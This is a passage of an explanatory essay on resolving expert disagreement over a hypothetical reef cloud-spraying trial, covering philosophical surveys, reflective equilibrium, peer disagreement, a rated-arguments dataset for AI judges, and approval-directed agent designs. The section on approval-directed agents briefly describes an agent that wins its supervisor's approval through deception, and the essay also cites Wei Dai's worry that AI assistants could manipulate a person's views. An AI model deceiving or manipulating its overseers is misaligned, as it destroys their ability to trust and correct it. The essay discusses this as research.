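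In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why such arguments rarely end a dispute. Mathematicians and scientists start from axioms and observations that are extremely hard to deny, whereas a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. Philosophers therefore often call an argument good if it has what Chalmers calls *dialectical power*, which requires that the support for its premises not depend on something too close to the conclusion. Such an argument might persuade an undecided reader, though not a committed opponent. If the AI just assumed that the towns have no right to refuse, its argument for E would fail this test, and even an ethicist who agreed with the conclusion could say so.

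### What philosophers believe

The best evidence on how far philosophers disagree comes from a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited in late 2020, or 23 per cent, completed the survey. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer to some questions, and many gave other answers, so the rows do not add up to 100.

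| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which approach to ethics is right? | virtue ethics 37.0, deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6 |
| Are there moral facts? | realism 62.1, anti-realism 26.1 |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people? | no 56.0, yes 22.0 |
| Should environmental ethics centre on human beings? | no 50.7, yes 42.2 |
| Is relying on intuitions among the most useful methods in philosophy? | yes 49.5, no 29.0 |
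| Are experiments on people's philosophical judgements among them? | no 35.9, yes 32.6 |

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some actions are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Each approach has the support of fewer than two in five philosophers. Conceptual analysis was the method that most respondents endorsed, at 70.9 per cent, but they were split almost evenly over experiments.

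They agreed more about some practical questions. About 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment was impermissible. People who disagree about moral theory can therefore still agree about a case, which is encouraging for anyone who has to judge a single plan.

The footbridge answers also bear on the reef. In the original trolley problem, 63.4 per cent said one should turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Pushing the man off the footbridge also kills one person to save five, yet at least 700 of the philosophers who would turn the trolley did not say that one should push him. Many of them presumably think it matters whether a death is a side effect or the means of saving the others. If so, they may object less to the trial than to the surgeon, because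 any harm to the fishing would be a side effect of the trial and not the means of saving the coral.

The sample is limited because fewer than a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, and most respondents work in the English-language analytic tradition. Bourget and Chalmers also compared respondents' answers with those they gave in an earlier survey in 2009, if they had taken it. Support for most positions within this group changed by less than two percentage points, which suggests that philosophers seldom change their minds, although some changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

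### Chalmers on convergence

Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He defines convergence as an increase in agreement over a period, and he counts the questions that seemed big at the start of it. Using those questions matters because the ones people consider big now are bound to be ones they disagree about.

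His first premise is that philosophers have converged less than scientists on any answers, true or false. His second is that, if so, they have also converged less on true answers. The second would fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, which he thinks unlikely. To support the first, he cites the 2009 survey, in which the leading view had less than 60 per cent support on 23 of 30 questions. He also points out that mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven more, while philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

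A post on OUPblog replies that philosophers do solve problems, but new problems on the same topic replace them. For example, philosophers of history used to ask how one historical event could cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others then developed accounts that tie causation less closely to laws, which removed the puzzle.

How convincing the reply is depends on how one counts questions. Philosophers have not answered "how does causation work?" if it has been one question since Hume, but they have answered quite a few questions if each generation's version counts separately. Chalmers can accept most of the reply, because he agrees that philosophers have settled many smaller questions, and he notes that they are especially good at ruling views out. One view he gives as an example is that knowledge is simply justified true belief, although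 Bourget and Chalmers found that 23.6 per cent of respondents in 2020 still accepted it or leaned towards it. Someone judging E may likewise find wide agreement that one argument for the trial fails, but no such agreement about the trial itself.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also finds no convergence on the big questions. The abstract of an LSE talk with the same title suggests looking for progress within small research communities instead of the whole profession. Most progress may happen there, but a small community can also agree because the people who disagreed have left. The circle of mathematicians who accept Mochizuki's proof shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell that kind of agreement from progress.

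### Reflective equilibrium

Ethicists have a standard method, though they do not always name it. John Rawls described it in 1971 as the search for *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. An ethicist might apply it to E as follows.

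1. She collects judgements she is confident about. She is sure that a doctor may not give a patient a risky drug the patient has refused. She is also sure that an ambulance may speed through a village whose residents never agreed to the extra danger. She has no firm view about the reef.
2. She proposes a principle: nobody may expose people to a risk they have not accepted. This fits the drug case but condemns the ambulance.
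3. She trusts her judgement about the ambulance more than the principle, so she limits the principle to serious risks. She counts a 3 per cent chance of losing a season's catch as serious, so the principle now forbids spraying near the two unwilling towns.
4. She tries a new case. A dam would protect thirty villages from deadly floods, but it has a 3 per cent chance of ruining the harvest of one village, which objects. She would build the dam, and her principle forbids it.
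5. She can give up either her judgement about the dam or the principle as it stands. She decides to allow a serious risk without consent if it protects other people from a much greater harm and the builders make good any loss.
6. She considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields. Her new principle mentions only harm to people, so she has to decide whether the death of coral matters in itself. She stops when her judgements, her principle and these wider views no longer conflict.

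Rawls wanted the judgements in step 1 to come from people who are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose. This sensibly excludes the company that sells the spraying equipment, but it also excludes the fishing families, who know best what a lost season means. The ethicist can still use information from the families, but their judgement of whether the risk is acceptable would not count.

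### Different resting points

At step 5, another ethicist with the same judgements might have kept the principle and concluded that nobody may build the dam. Her view would be just as consistent, and she would forbid spraying near the two towns. Critics object that if a method can lead careful people to opposite conclusions, it cannot justify either one.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a computer simulation to see how often this would happen. Each case was a string of yes-or-no features. Each of ten simulated agents had a rule consisting of one central case and a limit on how far an acceptable case could differ from it. The agents also had intuitions about some cases. When an intuition conflicted with the rule, an agent could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the limit.

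When the agents started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They often diverged even when they all started with the same rule. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because every conflict was another chance to choose differently. The agents converged well only when they also shared much else, such as the order in which they considered cases and their habits for resolving conflicts. Real ethicists would hardly ever meet these conditions. But the simulated agents could not talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that discussion probably explains much of the agreement people do reach.

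According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon answers the objection by arguing that reaching an equilibrium does not by itself justify a view. He thinks that when two people reach different equilibria, they should retrace their reasoning, find where they diverged, and ask which of them made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, which he sees as pluralism rather than as a sign that any view is acceptable.

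This is a good answer to the charge of relativism, but it is less useful to someone who has to approve or reject a plan. The two ethicists can trace their disagreement about the reef to the dam, which is much better than just exchanging verdicts. But if they then find both decisions about the dam reasonable, the method can't help them any further in deciding whether to spray.

### What counts as a reason

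The two ethicists agree that a town's refusal is a reason against exposing it to risk, but they disagree about when other reasons outweigh the refusal. A strict welfare theorist would count the refusal only as a sign of something else, such as how anxious the residents would be.

Changing the case shows how these positions differ. Suppose the towns refuse, but the residents would never learn of the trial and would be fully compensated for any loss. The welfare theorist would drop her objection completely, while the others would still count the refusal against the trial. More evidence about how anxious the residents are might change her verdict, but she and the others would disagree just as much about what matters.

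Ethicists disagree in a similar way about their own intuitions. Peter Singer argues that people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge because humans evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, and that this has no moral importance. He would therefore not count the reaction as evidence against a theory that requires pushing him. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that they can include Singer's argument among their background theories and revise the judgement if the argument is convincing. Singer thinks that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to empty.

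The worry about intuitions has experimental support. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. An evaluator who asks an ethicist about the dam and then the reef may get a different answer from one who asks about the reef first. It would be worth asking several ethicists and varying the order of the cases.

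### Learning that a peer disagrees

Suppose two experts have shared all their evidence and arguments, have equally good records, and still disagree. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers*. Philosophers are divided over whether each expert should treat the other's opinion as a reason to change their own.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks people should move toward the opinion of an equally reliable person who disagrees with them. He imagines splitting a restaurant bill with friends. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but a friend who is right as often as he is gets $45. He thinks he should then be about equally confident in the two answers. In his harder example, two doctors disagree about whether a patient's illness is better explained by a simpler theory or by one that fits the data slightly better. One doctor gives the simpler theory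 a 65 per cent chance of being right, and her colleague gives it 35 per cent. If the simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment, Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while admitting that her colleague's opinion has just as much support.

Adam Elga has defended a general rule of this kind, which Kelly calls the Equal Weight View in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010). Under this view, each person should give the peer's opinion the same weight as their own. If one is 50 per cent confident of something and the other 10 per cent, both should move to 30 per cent.

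Kelly rejects the equal-weight rule. He accepts it for two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, when there is nothing else to go on. But two experts also have the evidence behind their opinions, and one of them may have interpreted it better. In earlier work he held that how far each should move depends on whose opinion fitted that evidence. He also describes two people whose confidence differs slightly and who each recognise the other's level as perfectly reasonable. It is hard to see why either would have to move. A defender of equal weight can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but that is a very strong claim. In the PhilPapers survey, 70.2 per cent of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence could rationally disagree.

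Kelly is probably right that a good reading of the evidence does not become worthless when someone else misreads it, but the person who misread it usually feels just as sure. Christensen's advice is easier to follow because people don't need to know which of them made the mistake. They still need to know that they are peers, however, and Kelly points out that track records are much easier to compare in weather forecasting than in metaphysics. They are also hard to compare in ethics, since nobody can look up how often an ethicist has been right about consent.

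The equal-weight rule also has a problem when people disagree about the rule itself. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent confident in it and then meets three peers who are each 10 per cent confident. If she follows the rule, she moves to the average of the four, which is 30 per cent, so following the rule leads her to think it is probably wrong. Suppose she then adopts Kelly's earlier view instead, and calculates a restaurant bill as $43 when a peer gets $45. The equal-weight rule requires her to become unsure of her answer, but the view it led her to adopt allows her to stay close to $43 if she did the sum correctly, and she cannot do both.

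Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes any rule of giving ground on every subject. He proposes giving ground on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. The exception can look like special pleading, although a rule that people drop whenever a colleague disputes it would not guide them for long. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, renews the objection, and *More hope for conciliationism* defends the view. Christensen himself told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliationism than he should be by its own standard.

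A panel judging the reef plan could get stuck in the same way if it used the equal-weight rule to decide whether to adopt that rule. Someone has to choose the rule beforehand, and some panel members may reasonably think it is the wrong one.

### Five sources of disagreement

It helps to find out what experts disagree about before deciding how far they should adjust their views towards each other's. Most of the disputes so far are about one or more of five things.

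1. Different readings of the text. Ask each expert to restate the claim in their own words, and compare the results.
2. Different facts. Ask what each expects a particular measurement to show. The physicists who disagree about the mass of the W boson have a dispute of this kind.
3. Different thresholds. Ask how confident each expert is, and how confident they would need to be. Two physicists can agree that a signal is at four sigma and disagree about whether to announce a discovery.
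4. Different kinds of admissible evidence. Show each expert what the other relies on, and ask whether it should count at all. Dawid's critics would not accept a string theory without an experimental test, however long the search for alternatives had been.
5. Different values. Stipulate all the facts, and see whether the experts still disagree about what to do.

For claim C, suppose one statistician accepts the 3 per cent and another says 15. They might differ partly because one uses "harm" to mean a bad season and the other uses it to mean any noticeable loss. But suppose they mean the same thing, and all six bad runs came from the 20 runs in which the modellers had set a strong wind. The chance of harm was 30 per cent in those runs and zero in the other 180. The first statistician has in effect assumed that strong winds occur in one summer out of ten, and the second that they occur in every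 other summer. Wind records could settle this factual disagreement, but splitting the difference at 9 per cent would hide it.

If there are no wind records, the statisticians may disagree about whether a count of runs can support a probability. One might accept the modellers' settings as an expert estimate of how likely each wind is, while the other might say the modellers chose them to explore what could happen, so the count shows only that harm is possible. Another thousand runs with settings chosen the same way would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what evidence is admissible. The statisticians may also disagree about how precise an estimate must be before anyone acts on it. Even if the 200 runs were a random sample of possible summers, six bad ones would be compatible with a true risk of about 1 to 6 per cent, and one statistician may find that range too wide to act on.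 Deciding how large a fall in the catch counts as bad is a value judgment.

For claim E, the evaluator should start with what each ethicist means by consent, since a council vote and a petition can give opposite answers. The relevant facts include how much each town depends on fishing and whatever risk the statisticians settle on under C. Even if the ethicists agree on all this, they may differ on how much risk is acceptable without consent. Both might allow a one-in-a-thousand risk, while only one allows 3 per cent. They may also disagree about what counts as evidence, if one relies on her reaction to the dam and the other thinks such reactions prove nothing.

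To test whether the two ethicists' values differ, the evaluator can ask both to suppose that the risk is exactly 3 per cent, that the towns have clearly refused, and that the towns would receive full compensation for a lost catch. If one still says no because the towns refused, and the other still says yes because of the coral, further measurements of the clouds, wind or fish will not resolve their disagreement.

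## Choosing one evaluator, and what that leaves unsolved

When two ethicists agree on every fact about the reef but disagree about whether to spray, one way to end the argument is to let one person decide, as Byrnes did with his imaginary Alice. People often do the same in ordinary life, giving a referee or the author of an exam's answer key the last word on questions that others might answer differently.

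### What Alice settles

Suppose the company running the trial names Alice as the evaluator for claim E. She thinks nobody may expose people to a serious risk they have refused, unless doing so protects other people from a much greater harm. She rejects any spraying near the two unwilling towns because it would protect coral, not people. Ben, another ethicist, thinks saving a reef can also justify such a risk. He would have approved the plan, but the company no longer needs his opinion.

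The company doesn't need a voting rule either. With a panel of three, someone has to decide whether two votes are enough, and the panel may disagree about that too. Alice would also end the revision loop that never settled between the welfare book and the consent book, by overruling the welfare critique every time. If she scores many plans, her scores are easier to compare than scores from several people, because one person's 0.7 may be another's 0.5.

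It makes sense to let Alice decide how much risk is acceptable, but not to let her decide how large the risk is. The trial needs some limit on acceptable risk, and if she has the authority to set it, her limit applies. The size of the risk depends on the wind. If strong winds actually blow every other summer, the chance of a bad catch is 15 per cent, even if she sides with the statistician who puts it at 3 per cent.

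### A dataset with one main judge

The closest real counterpart to Alice is Emery Cooper of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She is the main rater for LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the collection that *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* describes. Each item pairs a position with a critique of it, and the raters score the critique. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

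Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the original paper. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and that she had rated all but 16 of the critiques. Several colleagues rated some of the same critiques as a check. The paper ranks AI models by how closely their ratings match Cooper's, which makes her the *reference rater*, the one person whose ratings count as the correct answers.

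A rater gives each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. One of the positions shows how they work. It claims to derive a statement about what someone ought to do from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

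One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another, aimed at premise 2, is that if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The table gives the scores from Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, in that order.

| Score | What it measures | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
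| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | how much of the critique is true | 0, 0.2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.9, 1 |
| Dead weight | how much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 1, 0.95, 1 |

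The first critique fails because premise 1 only reports a belief, so even someone who thinks that nobody has any moral duties could accept it. The second critique identifies the premise that the argument depends on to reach an "ought". Raters can agree about both critiques while disagreeing about whether a better argument could derive an "ought" from an "is". The whole dataset relies on this kind of agreement being possible.

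The product of a critique's strength and centrality is the proportion by which the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75 per cent chance. Refuting X completely would lower this to 50 per cent, a reduction of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of ⅓. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is ½ and the product is ⅙, which matches the fall in the chance of Z from 75 to 62.5 per cent. The rater starts with this product and adjusts it for such things as insight, errors and padding to get the overall score.

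### Six raters and 52 critiques

A test in the same paper shows how much the ratings depend on who gives them. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner all rated the same 52 critiques, which concerned 19 positions. Lukas Gloor rated 43 of them and Lukas Finnveden 23. The raters first worked without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings. Their instructions were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, never just because others disagreed. This rules out the kind of adjustment Christensen and Elga recommend, so if the raters followed the instructions, their ratings moved closer because of the reasons they heard in the discussion.

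The paper measures the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted sum of their differences. For any reasonably clear critique, the weights are 0.5 for overall score, 0.2 for strength times centrality, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. The distance ranges from 0 for identical ratings to a maximum of 1. On the critique of premise 1, Cooper and Nguyen differ by 0.05 in overall score and by 0.1 in strength times centrality, so the distance between their ratings is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.045.

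The raters' average distances from the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Most of the large disagreements between raters shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about.

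The final figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. With five raters, each is about a quarter further from the average of the other four than from the average of all five, so a distance of 0.06 becomes about 0.075. Direct comparisons with Cooper's first ratings avoid this problem and cover more critiques. Oesterheld's ratings differed from hers by an average of 0.139 over 209 critiques, Nguyen's by 0.151 over 103, and Kastner's by 0.159 over 127.

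A bigger limitation is who the raters were. The four who rated everything are colleagues at Redwood Research, and they wrote the paper with Ethan Perez of Anthropic. They found that conflicting intuitions caused much less disagreement than different readings of the text, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. That seems quite likely, since people who work together have often had the same arguments before and may have learned which intuitions their colleagues will accept. The test would be more informative if the raters included, for example, a Catholic moral theologian and an economist.

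Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretation of the text implausible. Another concerned a critique of the claim that a lack of money never makes anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the first free to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A test that uses her rating as the correct answer would penalise an AI model for agreeing with three of the four raters.

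The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70, with Cooper at 0.45. The raters disagreed about how far this objection was "priced in", meaning so obvious that anyone making the proposal must already have considered it. Alice would face the same problem on the reef if the AI's plan mentioned that two towns have refused, because she would have to decide whether a critic who brings up their refusal is adding anything.

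### The unspoken part of her standard

The instructions for these seven scores run to several pages, but the raters still had to use judgement that the instructions do not capture. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique is that the choice harms nobody, because the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this persuasive at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems with the principle behind it. A rater can score the critique on its initial appeal or take those problems into account. The raters generally tried to balance the two, but did not always agree on how.

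Scores in the middle of the scale were also hard to explain. When two raters disagreed about strength near the ends, at 0.01 and 0.1 for example, discussion usually turned up a clear reason. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they occasionally found no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3. Such differences matter little for separating very good critiques from very bad ones, but they matter a lot if a plan needs a 0.5 to pass.

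Alice doesn't need to be able to explain her scores as long as she does all the judging herself. She can give a plan 0.6 and be right by her own standard, even if she can't tell an engineer what would have made it a 0.4. Not being able to explain her scores becomes a problem only when a machine has to reproduce them. So Byrnes's complaint that he would not know what code to write still stands after a real person in Alice's role has written many pages of instructions and rated well over a thousand examples.

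### Her second look

Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the 52-critique test before she saw her colleagues' ratings or joined the discussion. Her first ratings had an average distance of 0.123 from the final average, and her rechecked ones 0.077. She could consult the best AI judges' ratings while she rechecked, but these seemed to help much less than looking again. The improvement was large even though part of it was to be expected, since her rechecked ratings presumably influenced her final ones, which are part of the average.

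So a rule that Cooper's judgement counts must also specify which of her judgements to use. Her second is usually the better choice, because she has had more time and may have caught mistakes. But she could look a third time, or rate the same critique next year in a different mood. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced the first release, says that the dataset keeps repeated ratings by the same person for some critiques. Keeping them is better than overwriting them, because users can then see how consistent the judge is.

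Noise of this kind limits what a test against human ratings can show. On LMCA's 100-point scale, random guessing would score 0 and reproducing the human ratings exactly would score 100. Cooper and colleagues expect that a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85, based on how much human raters differ from one another.

For the reef, suppose Alice rejects the trial on Monday, thinks about flood dams on Wednesday, and approves the trial on Thursday. If the company has agreed to follow her judgement, it can choose which day's verdict to follow. It needs a rule in advance, such as accepting only a verdict that she has reviewed after a week. Someone else would have to set the rule, since Alice might want a different one on Monday than on Thursday.

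### An idealised Alice

Alice also has limited time. Rating a short item in LMCA takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so Cooper's 1,445 ratings would have taken about 240 hours at ten minutes each. An AI system could draft that many versions of the reef plan in an afternoon, and each would take far longer to read than a short critique. So in most cases the evaluator has to be a prediction of what Alice would say.

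Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based a design for AI agents on such predictions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a human judge, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Arthur can assume Hugh has more time than anyone could spare, along with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Christiano also suggests letting several instances of Hugh communicate with each other.

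The way Hugh rates still matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing but that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the others. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a needless detour nearly full marks, such as 0.995, while still giving a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0. The detour's expected rating is then about 0.995, against 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur takes the detour. In the reef trial, a judge who rewarded only the best outcome would likewise let through a plan with a 3 per cent chance of ruining the catch.

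One advantage of Christiano's design is that nobody has to write down Hugh's whole standard in advance, because Arthur can predict what Hugh would think when a new situation arises. Hugh can also improve over time, or approve a better judge to replace him. If Hugh rates carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to act half-heartedly rather than work against him.

But the design adds terms that are hard to define. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes a version in which the agent picks the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection", and notes that a formal definition would have to cover both "the operator" and "upon reflection". The second is especially hard because reflection can change people. Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might care less about the real world, or come to believe he was living in a simulation. He suggests asking what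 Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This is much safer, but it gives up most of the extra wisdom that made the idealised judge attractive. The length of the reflection also affects the verdict, so someone has to choose it without the idealised Hugh's help.

Byrnes returned to the idea in 2026 in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, where he explains that an agent that seeks high ratings from its supervisor can get them by deceiving the supervisor. An agent that judges its plans by the supervisor's present standards has less reason to deceive, because the supervisor would disapprove of the plan to do so. Byrnes compares the second agent to a man who admires an honest friend and would love the friend's praise, but is put off by the thought of winning it with a lie.

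However, the agent might need to judge billions or trillions of plans, so it has to use a learned substitute for the supervisor. Byrnes describes two problems with this, both taken from the AI researcher Abram Demski. The substitute may diverge from the real person, and it may know no more than she does. If Alice has never heard of cloud droplets, an imitation of her can't tell whether the AI has misdescribed the risk to the towns. Byrnes rejects Christiano's technical solutions to both problems and says he does not know whether a safe design exists.

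A commenter on the post adds that no feedback would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Christiano's partial answer is to make Arthur occasionally consult the real Hugh on important matters, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. This would reveal where Arthur had misjudged Hugh but not where Hugh himself was wrong, and nobody has an answer key to check Hugh against on conceptual questions.

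Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI safety, argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed. He thinks this may take at least several decades. Suppose Alice spends a month discussing the reef with a team of AI assistants and changes her mind about consent. She may have learned something, or they may have talked her into it. Telling the two apart requires some account of good philosophical reasoning, which the company hoped to avoid needing when it appointed her. This seems a stronger objection than the worry about definitions, because it would apply even to a perfect simulation of Alice.

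### An AI model as the one evaluator

The company could appoint an AI model instead of Alice. A model can read every draft, and it may seem more neutral than an ethicist with known opinions. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this impression in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, using questions that divide people. In one moral dilemma, a virus threatens to paralyse four patients, and doctors could save them with bone marrow from a fifth, but the procedure would paralyse the donor. The researchers used only dilemmas on which at most 70 per cent of the people asked had given the same answer.

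In one role, the models answered the question themselves and could call it debatable. In another, they compared two short arguments for opposite answers and could declare a tie. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral, in per cent.

| Model | Public controversies, answering | Public controversies, comparing | Moral dilemmas, answering | Moral dilemmas, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
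| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 84 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0.3 | 74 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 79 | 14 |

A model that labels a question debatable may therefore still pick a side almost every time it judges. This is not always a fault, since a person can also think a question is open and prefer one essay about it. The instructions asked the judges to consider accuracy and depth, among other things, and two arguments are rarely equally good.

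Two other findings are harder to explain that way. When models debated a question in front of a judge model, the share of ties depended mostly on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 per cent of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65 per cent. The judges also often used utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas, for example by favouring the option that saved more lives. A judge that reasons this way would probably favour the welfare book over the consent book on the reef. By choosing that software, the company would have taken a side, perhaps without anyone noticing.

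Scoring the arguments one at a time made most of the models more neutral. On the moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave both sides the same mark about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it compared them directly. Some of this difference may arise because a scale from 0 to 10 leaves little room for small distinctions. But it suggests that people who use an AI evaluator should check whether its verdict changes with the format.

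All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a weak guide to how often current models take sides. The study also points out that neutrality is sometimes the wrong goal. An evaluator that called every moral dispute a tie would be no use to a company that has to decide whether to spray. The study does show that an even-handed answer to a question is poor evidence of how the same model will judge a plan.

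Some philosophers would object to an AI judge even if its verdicts matched Alice's. The Prindle Institute, in an article about Anthropic's model Claude, asks why being able to model moral judgement should be the same as being able to exercise it. It cites Aristotle's remark that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or with another person's guidance, without knowing grammar. This may not matter for a single plan, since the towns bear the same risk either way. It matters more if the company relies on the model for years, because a model that only imitates good judgement may go wrong on a plan unlike those it has seen.

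### Who chooses the judge

Whether the evaluator is Alice, an idealised Hugh or a piece of software, somebody has to choose it, and they need some way to recognise good judgement. This is a version of an ancient puzzle, the *problem of the criterion*, which Chisholm (1982) calls one of the most important and difficult problems in philosophy. He asks what we know and how we decide whether we know it. It seems that people need a criterion to pick out the things they know, but can find the right one only by looking at things they already know.

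The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* sets out the three responses Chisholm considered. *Particularists* start with particular things they take to be true and work out a criterion from them. *Methodists* start with a criterion and use it to decide what is true. *Sceptics* say that people need a criterion to identify what is true and need to know what is true to find a criterion, so they can do neither. Chisholm thought all three beg the question, because each begins with an assumption that the other two reject. He preferred particularism because it at least lets people make progress, but he did not claim it solves the problem.

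A methodist would choose a judge by a general rule, such as requiring a chair in ethics and no financial interest in the trial. Chisholm objected that methodism's broad starting point is arbitrary and can lead people to reject things they plainly know. His objection applies fairly well here, because professors of ethics disagree about consent as much as anyone does, and a ban on financial interests would exclude the fishing families, as Rawls's conditions did.

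A particularist would test the candidates on clear cases. A judge who praised the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise, or who let the surgeon kill his visitor, would fail. This is a good way to exclude bad judges, and people with very different moral theories could accept the results. But Alice and Ben would both pass, because they both forbid the refused drug and allow the speeding ambulance and the dam. They disagree about cases where people refuse a risk that would benefit only nature. Anyone who put such a case in the test would first have to decide the right answer, which would effectively mean judging the reef plan.

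The encyclopedia also describes reflective equilibrium as a response to the problem. A company could appoint Alice based on her verdicts in clear cases, follow her on harder ones, and replace her if too many of her verdicts seemed wrong. People choose referees and editors in much the same way, and it works well when they can later see who was right. For a claim like E, "seemed wrong" means seemed wrong to whoever can replace her. If the company can replace her, she is independent only until she rejects something it badly wants.

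Naming one evaluator therefore prevents conflicting verdicts, but the two sides will still argue over values when they choose the evaluator. The towns will ask for Alice and the company for Ben, for the same reasons they disagreed about the trial. Choosing early enough can still help. If towns and companies choose an evaluator for all such projects before any project has been proposed, they don't yet know which verdicts they will want. They may find it easier to agree on someone careful, and they can't pick her for her view of this particular reef.

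## Writing the standard down

Even if the towns and the company agree on Alice, she can't read every draft of the plan. Other people, or an AI model, will have to apply her standard using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. Alice can write down her conclusions fairly easily, but she will find it harder to write down which steps from evidence to conclusion she accepts, because people seldom spell those out until someone challenges them.

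### Claim, data, warrant and backing

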